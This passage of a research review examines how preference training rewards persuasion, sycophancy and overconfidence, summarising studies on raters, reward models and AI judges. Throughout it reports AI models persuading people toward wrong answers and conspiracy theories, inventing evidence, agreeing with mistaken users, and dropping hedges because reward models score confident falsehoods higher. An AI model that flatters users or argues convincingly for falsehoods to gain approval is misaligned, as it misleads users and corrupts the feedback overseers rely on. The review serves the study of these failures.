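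Claude's influence faded during the quiz. At the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about one point per question. Almost all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. On those questions, its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz. Its success rate did not decline significantly when it argued for the right answer. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. People who resisted a human persuader showed no such drop.

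This suggests that people learned to distrust the model after seeing it defend something they knew was false, though the analysis was exploratory and the models' repetitive style may also have contributed. Raters can only learn this way if they can recognise the same model from one question to the next, so those who compare answers from unnamed models have less chance to learn which ones are misleading.

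Liu and colleagues searched the chats for the source of Claude's advantage over human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for humans, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". When the researchers tested five features of the text together, only the use of these words still explained a significant part of Claude's lead. DeepSeek used them even more often but was less persuasive overall, so confident vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation.

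The quiz takers had little attachment to their answers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs that people care about more. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model. The experimenters randomly instructed the model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. An automated check against web sources rated 91% of the theories as false.

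In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The results were similar with the standard GPT-4o, where belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. On average, then, the model was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But large changes in belief were more common when it did. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

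Truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 10 points with every model. It may therefore be easier to get someone to rate a claim favourably in private than to endorse it publicly.

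### Misled people can give better ratings

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to rate the AI. In the first experiment, those who had heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, while those who had heard the case against it rated them 3.84. The first group also scored the AI higher for telling them something new, 6.15 against 5.14 out of 10, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI grew slightly more, and they did not think the AI was more biased. The second experiment, with the standard GPT-4o, produced the same pattern, though the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant. One pooled result for all four experiments goes in the opposite direction and contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion, so the finding is best supported for the two experiments with separate figures.

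This matters for preference training because developers ask raters for much the same judgments about how informative, well argued and pleasant to deal with an answer is. The participants gave their ratings before the researchers told them that the AI might have made things up. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and in the first experiment belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. But in ordinary preference training, the reward depends on the first rating, and usually nobody corrects the rater later.

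Optimisation could amplify the seemingly small difference of 0.27 on a five-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the misled group would rate the arguments higher than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. Treated as a Bradley-Terry preference, 59% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36. Starting from an even split between misleading and truthful arguments, an optimisation pressure of 5 would raise the misleading share to 86%. This is only an illustration, since no one in the experiment compared the two kinds of argument side by side.

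The cause of the higher ratings is uncertain. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims seem more informative, and that people felt affirmed when the AI supported a theory they already found partly credible. If the second explanation is right, the higher ratings partly reflect a preference for agreement.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. Part of the change came from about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory. In those, it made no real attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts.

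When it did try, it kept 64% of its earlier persuasive effect. It could select suggestive facts, leave out context or combine true statements to imply something false. A rater who checked every sentence would find little to correct in such an answer. Checking individual claims therefore reduces the reward for misleading people but does not remove it.

The fourth experiment tested four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Since people could be persuaded in either direction, the outcome depended heavily on whether the model would argue for the theory. The experiment does not show which part of GPT-5.2's training produced this behaviour.

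### Fatigue, strain and judgments made up on the spot

Raters may also approve wrong answers because of their working conditions, or because they have no settled opinion to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a partly accurate account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

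No real annotation system swaps answers in this way, and participants could no longer see the other answer to compare. Still, the experiment shows that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater judged the answer carefully. Wu also trained reward models on data with deliberately reversed choices. Reversing the 30% of choices where the two answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it intact. Raters are also most likely to improvise when the two answers are close in quality.

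In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters contradict themselves. They searched two public collections of ratings for cases where the same person had judged very similar material twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of these cases in one collection and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, scoring one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0.

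Such errors may not cancel out. In the collection of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The ratings also concerned harm, which often has no agreed right answer, so they do not directly show how often people approve false statements.

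Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting ratings into four kinds: those with no opinion behind them, those the rater constructs on the spot from whatever stands out, errors caused by the rating task, and genuine preferences. Of 44 contradictory pairs, they put 25 in the first kind and 14 in the second. They measured the contradictions, but the sorting depends on their interpretation. The second kind matters most for persuasion, because a confident tone or a striking detail has more influence on someone who had no view beforehand.

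Evidence on fatigue is thinner. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last batches. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between the labellers fell most steeply. This is consistent with people labelling without much thought, but there were only three of them, and they were judging sentiment rather than comparing answers.

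Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. They have not measured this effect, but they present predictions, a plan for testing them, and a calculation of how such an effect would change the overall preference data. If a fifth of judgments came from stressed raters, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one type of answer, that type's overall share would rise by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

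Time pressure is a plausible reason that raters miss errors, but none of these studies varied the time allowed. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study may have caught few of the errors because they rushed, lacked knowledge or had little reward for checking.

### How closely these participants resemble raters in training

The participants in the studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu most closely resemble paid annotators, because they were paid to read and judge pairs of AI answers. They lacked the close guidance that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that a trained and well-motivated group might do better. The undergraduates in the study by Zhu and colleagues resemble annotators whom a developer has matched to a subject. Their high accuracy suggests that hiring people who can solve the problem protects against wrong answers better than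 giving explanations to people who cannot.

Ordinary chatbot users and voters on comparison sites are more like the participants in the exam and conspiracy studies, who either faced problems they mostly could not solve or came with a half-formed belief.

The quiz takers were less like the raters used in training, because they chose answers to questions and never judged the quality of a response. Their pay also gave them a reason to resist persuasion, as it did in the exam study. Most raters lack this incentive, because a developer can pay for correct verdicts only on questions whose answers someone already knows. However, the persuaders in the quiz and conspiracy studies were told to win the argument. A model that produces candidate answers for annotators normally has no such instruction, so those experiments show how far a persuader can move people, not how far one usually does.

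Comparing two answers may also offer some protection. When one is right and the other wrong, the rater sees a case for each, much like the participants in the exam study who read arguments for and against and approved the fewest wrong answers. But if both answers contain the same error, the comparison gives the rater no hint of it, and the more convincing answer earns the reward.

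## Whether raters reward agreement or correction

When a user is mistaken, a model can try to change the user's mind or agree, which is easier. If raters reward agreement, a model may lose reward by correcting the user, and preference training will favour conceding over persuading. Researchers who have looked for this preference in large collections of raters' choices usually find it, but its size depends on who the raters were and what the user had claimed.

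### What predicted raters' choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential argument that human feedback encourages agreement. The researchers tested five 2023 assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers examined the feedback itself.

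"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs and preferences. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that the rater chose an answer, with the other features held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

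Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. All of these effects were small, and the strongest raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%.

The regression cannot show that raters wanted flattery, because "matching the user's views" covered preferences as well as beliefs, and true beliefs as well as false ones. For example, a short answer matches the views of a user who says they dislike long answers, but it isn't sycophantic.

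### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 was to call them true. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked what the assistant thought. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply: a bare contradiction ("That seems wrong to me"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user. For the persuasive paragraphs only, they told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

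The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing paragraph above the bare contradiction for 95% of the misconceptions. The bare contradiction probably scored low partly because it tells the user almost nothing. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing paragraph, but at the hardest level the agreeing paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time. A model has to argue for a correction to be rewarded for it.

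The researchers then showed each pair of explained correction and agreeing paragraph to five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not allowed to look anything up, and they were not the users who held the beliefs. The experiment therefore tested whether outsiders could tell a good argument for something false from a good argument for something true. It could not show whether people like to hear their own mistakes confirmed, so the crowdworkers' errors are better evidence that false arguments can persuade raters than that raters reward a model for giving in to them.

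### What optimisation did with these preferences

Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, to select answers and to train a model. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising an argument more when the user says they like it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

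Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 draws reduced the second and third kinds of sycophancy, but the first and third kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In an older Anthropic model, the first and second increased and the third showed no clear trend. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training stages must have contributed to it.

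The researchers improved the reward model without collecting new judgments. They placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently chose less sycophantic answers. The original reward model therefore contained information about truth that it did not fully use when scoring ordinary conversations.

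The shortfall was largest on the hardest misconceptions. The highest-scoring of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic was still sycophantic for about 75% of these misconceptions. A selector that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have reduced that to about 25%.

### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

A rater who prefers agreement may be rewarding the model for confirming something true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged the user's claims as well as the answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. Of these, 18,060 came from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters in five countries.

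The grader was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It listed the user's claims and labelled each one, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). If an answer didn't challenge a claim that needed correction, the grader flagged it as inappropriate agreement.

The researchers checked whether the answer each rater preferred was more or less agreeable than the one the rater rejected. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so.

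| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the two answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

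Splitting the margins by the type of claim shows where the preference comes from. These are some of the groups that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
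| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If raters simply liked flattery, the margins should stay large when the claim is wrong. But the margin for invalid moral claims was far smaller than the margin for valid factual ones in HH-RLHF, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its largest margin in this table was for invalid moral claims, where agreement was least appropriate. Such a claim might be a user's one-sided case for taking revenge on a landlord, and voters evidently liked answers that took the user's side.

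Some of these groups are small. The researchers report any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on only 100 could easily be off by 13 points by chance. The difference between +23.4 and −2.3 is suggestive, but the true margin behind the −2.3 may well be zero. The labels are also coarse. A typical conversation contained two or more claims and took the label of the worst one, so the invalid claim in a conversation about morals may not have been the moral one.

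The American raters in Community Alignment also look less resistant to false claims than its raters as a whole. Their margin for agreement was +10.1 on invalid factual claims, based on 375 comparisons, but −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves. They seem to have tolerated agreement on facts more readily than flattery.

Raters also responded to what the user seemed to want. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 when the user sounded closed to disagreement and +13.4 when the user invited criticism. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, the margin was −3.5, so voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

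### How much of the simple story survives

The flags for inappropriate agreement are the most direct evidence. Pairs in which only the preferred answer was flagged were slightly more common than pairs in which only the rejected answer was, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a sound claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

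These small differences can still matter after training. In most pairs, either both answers or neither were flagged for inappropriate agreement, which makes the overall gap look smaller. When only one answer was flagged, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Using the same conversion as for the conspiracy ratings, 58% gives a reward gap of 0.32, and an optimisation pressure of 5 would raise inappropriate agreement from half of the answers to 83%. This is a rough estimate because it uses the raw win rate instead of Shapira and colleagues' mixed-pair bias statistic.

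Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model might also learn to favor agreement from sound judgments. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will have good reasons to reward agreement, but the model may learn that agreement is good in itself. It could then reward agreement with false claims. They did not test this by training a model on the data, but in a separate experiment they found that the wording of an AI judge's instructions can create a similar pressure.

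Requests for personal advice often have no correct answer to grade against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 such requests from three other collections. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The raters therefore mainly preferred a gentler manner, which a model can use while disagreeing. People often accept the framing too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used GPT-4o to score human replies to open-ended advice questions, and found that 63% accepted the framing and only 19% were emotionally validating.

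### What an AI grader may miss

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against human labels. On 299 answers labelled by three of the researchers, it matched the majority 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. It matched expert labels on 92 of 99 further examples.

Agreement between AI graders was much weaker. The researchers also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade many of the same pairs. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three still found a positive overall margin in every dataset, from +1.5 to +10.6, so the direction of the overall result is fairly secure. The researchers reported the split by type of claim for only one grader, so those figures depend on one model's judgment.

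Random grading errors would mostly shrink the margins and hide part of a real preference. Errors in judging the user's claims are more troublesome because they can make a reward for sycophancy appear in the table as a reward for accuracy. If the grader makes the same mistake as the user, it will label the false claim valid and count agreement as appropriate. This is most likely for popular, plausible misconceptions, which raters are also least likely to catch.

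The grader also does not account for other reasons for preferring an answer. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be longer, clearer or better informed. The regression by Sharma and colleagues controlled for such features but not for whether the user was right, so neither study adjusted for both.

### Do people who wrote the prompt reward agreement more?

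One conjecture is that the datasets differ because some raters wrote the prompts themselves and others did not. A rater who wrote the prompt may hold the belief it expresses, and would then have to accept being wrong to reward a correction. An independent rater has no such stake. If this difference matters, raters who wrote the prompt should reward agreement more than independent raters do.

Raters who asked the question themselves could also reward correction more than outside raters do. Someone with a real question may need a true answer more than an outsider does, and the outsider may share the popular misconception. In a middle case, an outsider rewards agreement because the user appears to want it.

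The margins appear to fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, and the margin there is +8.6. Sources disagree about whether raters also wrote the prompts for HH-RLHF, which has the largest margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its raters as choosing answers "as if they had written the requests". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected the data, report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the crowdworkers did write them. They chatted with the model on topics of their choice and picked one of two answers at every turn.

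These crowdworkers may not have believed what they wrote, because they were paid to keep conversations going. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of the data, so the margin may partly reflect the habits of a small group.

Community Alignment has the smallest margin, close to zero. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that its raters opened some conversations with a prompt the researchers had prepared and others with their own, and always wrote the later messages themselves. This makes it a poor example of independent rating despite its small margin.

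The dataset differs from the other two in many other ways. Its raters chose among four answers, went through a training phase and earned between $28 and $90 an hour. For the opening turn, its creators asked a model for three answers representing diverse values and added one ordinary answer. Users made claims about themselves in 37% of the Community Alignment conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. The margin was only +0.7 in the English part alone, so language does not explain why it is low, but any of the other differences might.

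The available comparisons therefore do not settle the conjecture. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment were all outsiders, so their ratings cannot be compared with those of prompt writers. In the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI more highly when it supported a theory they half believed. This fits the conjecture, but no outsiders rated the same conversations.

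Community Alignment could provide a partial test, because the same people rated answers to prepared prompts and to their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not split their results by prompt type, and people's own prompts may cover different subjects from the prepared ones. In a better test, the writer of each prompt and several outsiders would judge the same pair of answers, and fact-checkers would establish whether the writer was right.

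### What a penalty for contradiction does to persuasion

If raters dislike contradiction, a model that disagrees with them starts at a disadvantage even when it is right. With the reward gap of 0.32 estimated from HH-RLHF, a correction would have to earn 0.32 more reward for other qualities, such as clarity or evidence, to score as well as agreement. A model can also make up this gap by sounding confident or inventing evidence, because the penalty for disagreeing does not depend on how the model persuades the rater.

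A moderate penalty can still discourage bad arguments. Suppose a model disagrees with a user, and the rater approves 60% of answers that concede. If the model argues its case, the rater approves 75% of the time when the model is right and 50% when it is wrong. A model that can distinguish the two cases gets the most approval by arguing when it is right and conceding when it is wrong, which is what developers want. If raters approved 80% of concessions, it would get the most approval by always conceding, and if they approved 40%, by always arguing. These figures are invented, but they show that whether training favors arguing over conceding depends on how often raters approve concessions.

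The helpful middle case is fragile. If the model learns to argue for false claims well enough to win approval 65% of the time, arguing gets more approval than conceding even when the model is wrong. The case also depends on the model distinguishing its correct answers from its errors. At the original rates, a model that cannot do this and is right in half of its disagreements would get 62.5% approval by always arguing, so it would defend its errors along with its correct answers. If it were right in only 30% of its disagreements, always arguing would get 57.5%, and it would get more approval by always conceding, including when the user was wrong.

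## What reward models and AI judges learn to score

During training, a reward model or an AI judge scores most of the policy's answers, and people see few of them. Raters' preferences therefore reach the policy through what the scoring model has learned about them. Researchers can test what it has learned by having it score two answers that differ in a single respect. In most of these tests, expressing doubt lowers an answer's score even when the answer is wrong. Results are more mixed on whether scoring models reward agreement with mistaken users.

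### How a slight preference becomes a rule

Suppose raters pick the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20, so a reward model that fits this data exactly scores the confident answer 0.2 points higher every time, even though raters pick the hesitant one 45% of the time. Best-of-N sampling among otherwise equal candidates would therefore always keep a confident one.

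A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, but it can also learn to score a feature that raters don't care about. For example, it can easily detect the phrase "I'm not sure" but may lack the knowledge to detect a mistake about glass, so it may use confidence as a stand-in for correctness.

In a hypothetical example of this effect, 80% of confident answers and 50% of hesitant ones are right. Raters compare a confident answer with a hesitant one and ignore tone. When exactly one is right, they choose it 75% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. They therefore pick the confident answer in 57.5% of comparisons. A reward model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones will learn to give confident answers a bonus of 0.3 points, even when they are wrong. If training then makes the policy sound confident about everything, the reward model will still give the bonus,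 although confidence no longer indicates correctness.

### Answers that express doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of overconfidence in 2023 chatbots. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time.

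The raters' preference was far weaker. Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets used to train the reward model. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They were biased against doubt but did not favour emphasis, since they chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Even if a 9% difference means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, the log-odds are only 0.18.

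Part of this difference may come from the test. The replies broke off before naming a city, so the reward model was scoring fragments unlike the texts it had trained on.

A plain statement can be as persuasive as an emphatic one. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw difficult questions about capitals with only the opening of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a plain or strengthened opening, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedged one. A policy can therefore gain trust just by dropping its hedges. Among the GPT-3 models in the study, the base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges.

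*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects the reward given to complete answers. The researchers attached a confidence score to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy more reward, whether a benchmark had marked the answer as better or worse. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence, the reward models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

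The researchers tried two remedies. One was to retrain the reward model so that high confidence raised the score of answers raters had chosen and lowered the score of answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone and changed the reward during training:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without the confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 3.8 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and 2.2 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 if the stated confidence is 0.9, and 1.8 if it is 0.1. High confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average.

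After ordinary RLHF, Llama 3 8B had an average gap of 17.3 points between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of common-sense questions that it answered without reasoning first. The retrained reward model reduced the gap to 12.1 points and the adjusted formula reduced it to 4.6, with accuracy still close to 77%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the model was right less than half the time, and the adjusted formula reduced the gap only from 42.5 points to 34.9.

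Both remedies are easier to apply because they don't require anyone to know which answers are right, but this also ties the policy's confidence to raters' approval. If raters tend to like a particular false answer, both methods reward the policy for stating it confidently.

### Newer reward models still penalise hedging

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five reward models, including the top model on RewardBench 2, a standard ranking. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. When X is wrong, the hedged version is better because it warns the reader. The middle columns of the table give the lowest and highest results across the four sets. The last column shows the drop, in percentage points, in how often a reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one when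 the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model (billions of parameters) | Hedged wrong answer outscored the direct one | The same, after correction | Cost of hedging a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama (8) | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen (8) | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen (0.6) | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 points |
| Allen AI, Llama (8) | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 points |
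| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 points |

Before correction, the direct wrong answer usually beat the hedged version in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the Allen AI model on questions with plausible wrong options, where the hedged version won 62.6% of the time.

The OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest penalty for hedging of the five when given complete answers. This supports the suspicion that the fragments exaggerated its bias. But it was also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had less accuracy to lose. The newer models are better at evaluating answers in general, and they penalised hedging more.

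Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. They found a direction corresponding to hedging by subtracting a model's average activations on direct answers from its average activations on hedged ones. They then removed that direction from each answer's activations before the last layer computed the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, this removes the direction's contribution to it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

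After the correction, on questions where a reward model could identify the right answer, it usually scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged one. This was true in all 20 combinations. On questions where it could not, it usually scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20. So the activations already held some information about which questions were difficult for the reward model, but the general penalty for hedging had outweighed it.

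The remedy is incomplete. A hedged wrong answer should always score higher than a direct wrong answer, but with the corrected models it did so only 44% to 83% of the time. With the uncorrected rewards, a policy can raise its score by deleting "I'm not sure". Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards for hedging, so the correction's effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

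### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of models and people on five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. Both versions were rewrites, so that signs of rewriting would not distinguish them. Three people judged each pair. The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and with three AI judges.

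Averaged over the features, the models' verdict conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, conflicts were least common on list formatting, at about 15%, and most common on jargon and vagueness, where they exceeded 50%. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it just 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn to apply a weak preference like this consistently.

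Correlations show a similar pattern. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People slightly disliked these features, while the reward model tended to score them higher, so its correlation was both opposite in direction and stronger.

The comparison probably overstates the difference in reward. The response with the higher reward model score wins every time, however small the gap, whereas people's votes vary, so even a small bonus can produce a high correlation. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were also not the raters whose ratings were used as training data.

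Of the five features, vagueness has the clearest connection with persuasion. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less, but the AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The users had expressed opinions, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the flattering replies praised the question or endorsed its assumptions. The result is therefore more about fawning than about agreeing with factual errors.

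Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to train the biases away. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. The models' rate of disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so training them against flattery moved them further from people's choices.

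Attempts to correct a bias towards long answers can overshoot in the same way. Fein and colleagues found that the Allen AI reward model scored a right answer to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one 81% of the time. When they padded the right answer with more explanation, the figure fell to 56%. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, and the models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a fully explained right one.

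### Rewards for agreeing with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap between the rewards for endorsing and correcting a user's mistake on each prompt. They took factual questions and added a mistaken user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's earlier answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to endorse the mistake and 64 under an instruction to correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

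The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly larger when the user disputed an earlier answer. These reward models therefore did not favour agreement in general, but they would still push a policy towards the user's error on about a third of the prompts.

The researchers sorted the prompts by whether the reward gap was positive or negative, using answers from one model, and then applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary answers from another. As N grew, answers agreed with the user's error more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on those with a negative gap, as the theory of the reward gap suggests.

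Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model agreed with mistaken users more often overall, even though the reward favored correction on most prompts. This can happen if agreement is already rare on those prompts and so has little room to fall, but has more room to rise on the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting model agrees with the user 10% of the time on the 65% of prompts where correction is rewarded, and 40% of the time on the rest. If training lowers agreement to 2% on the first group and raises it to 80% on the second, overall agreement grows from 20.5% to 29.3%. Other parts of the training may also have contributed to the increase that Shapira and colleagues observed.

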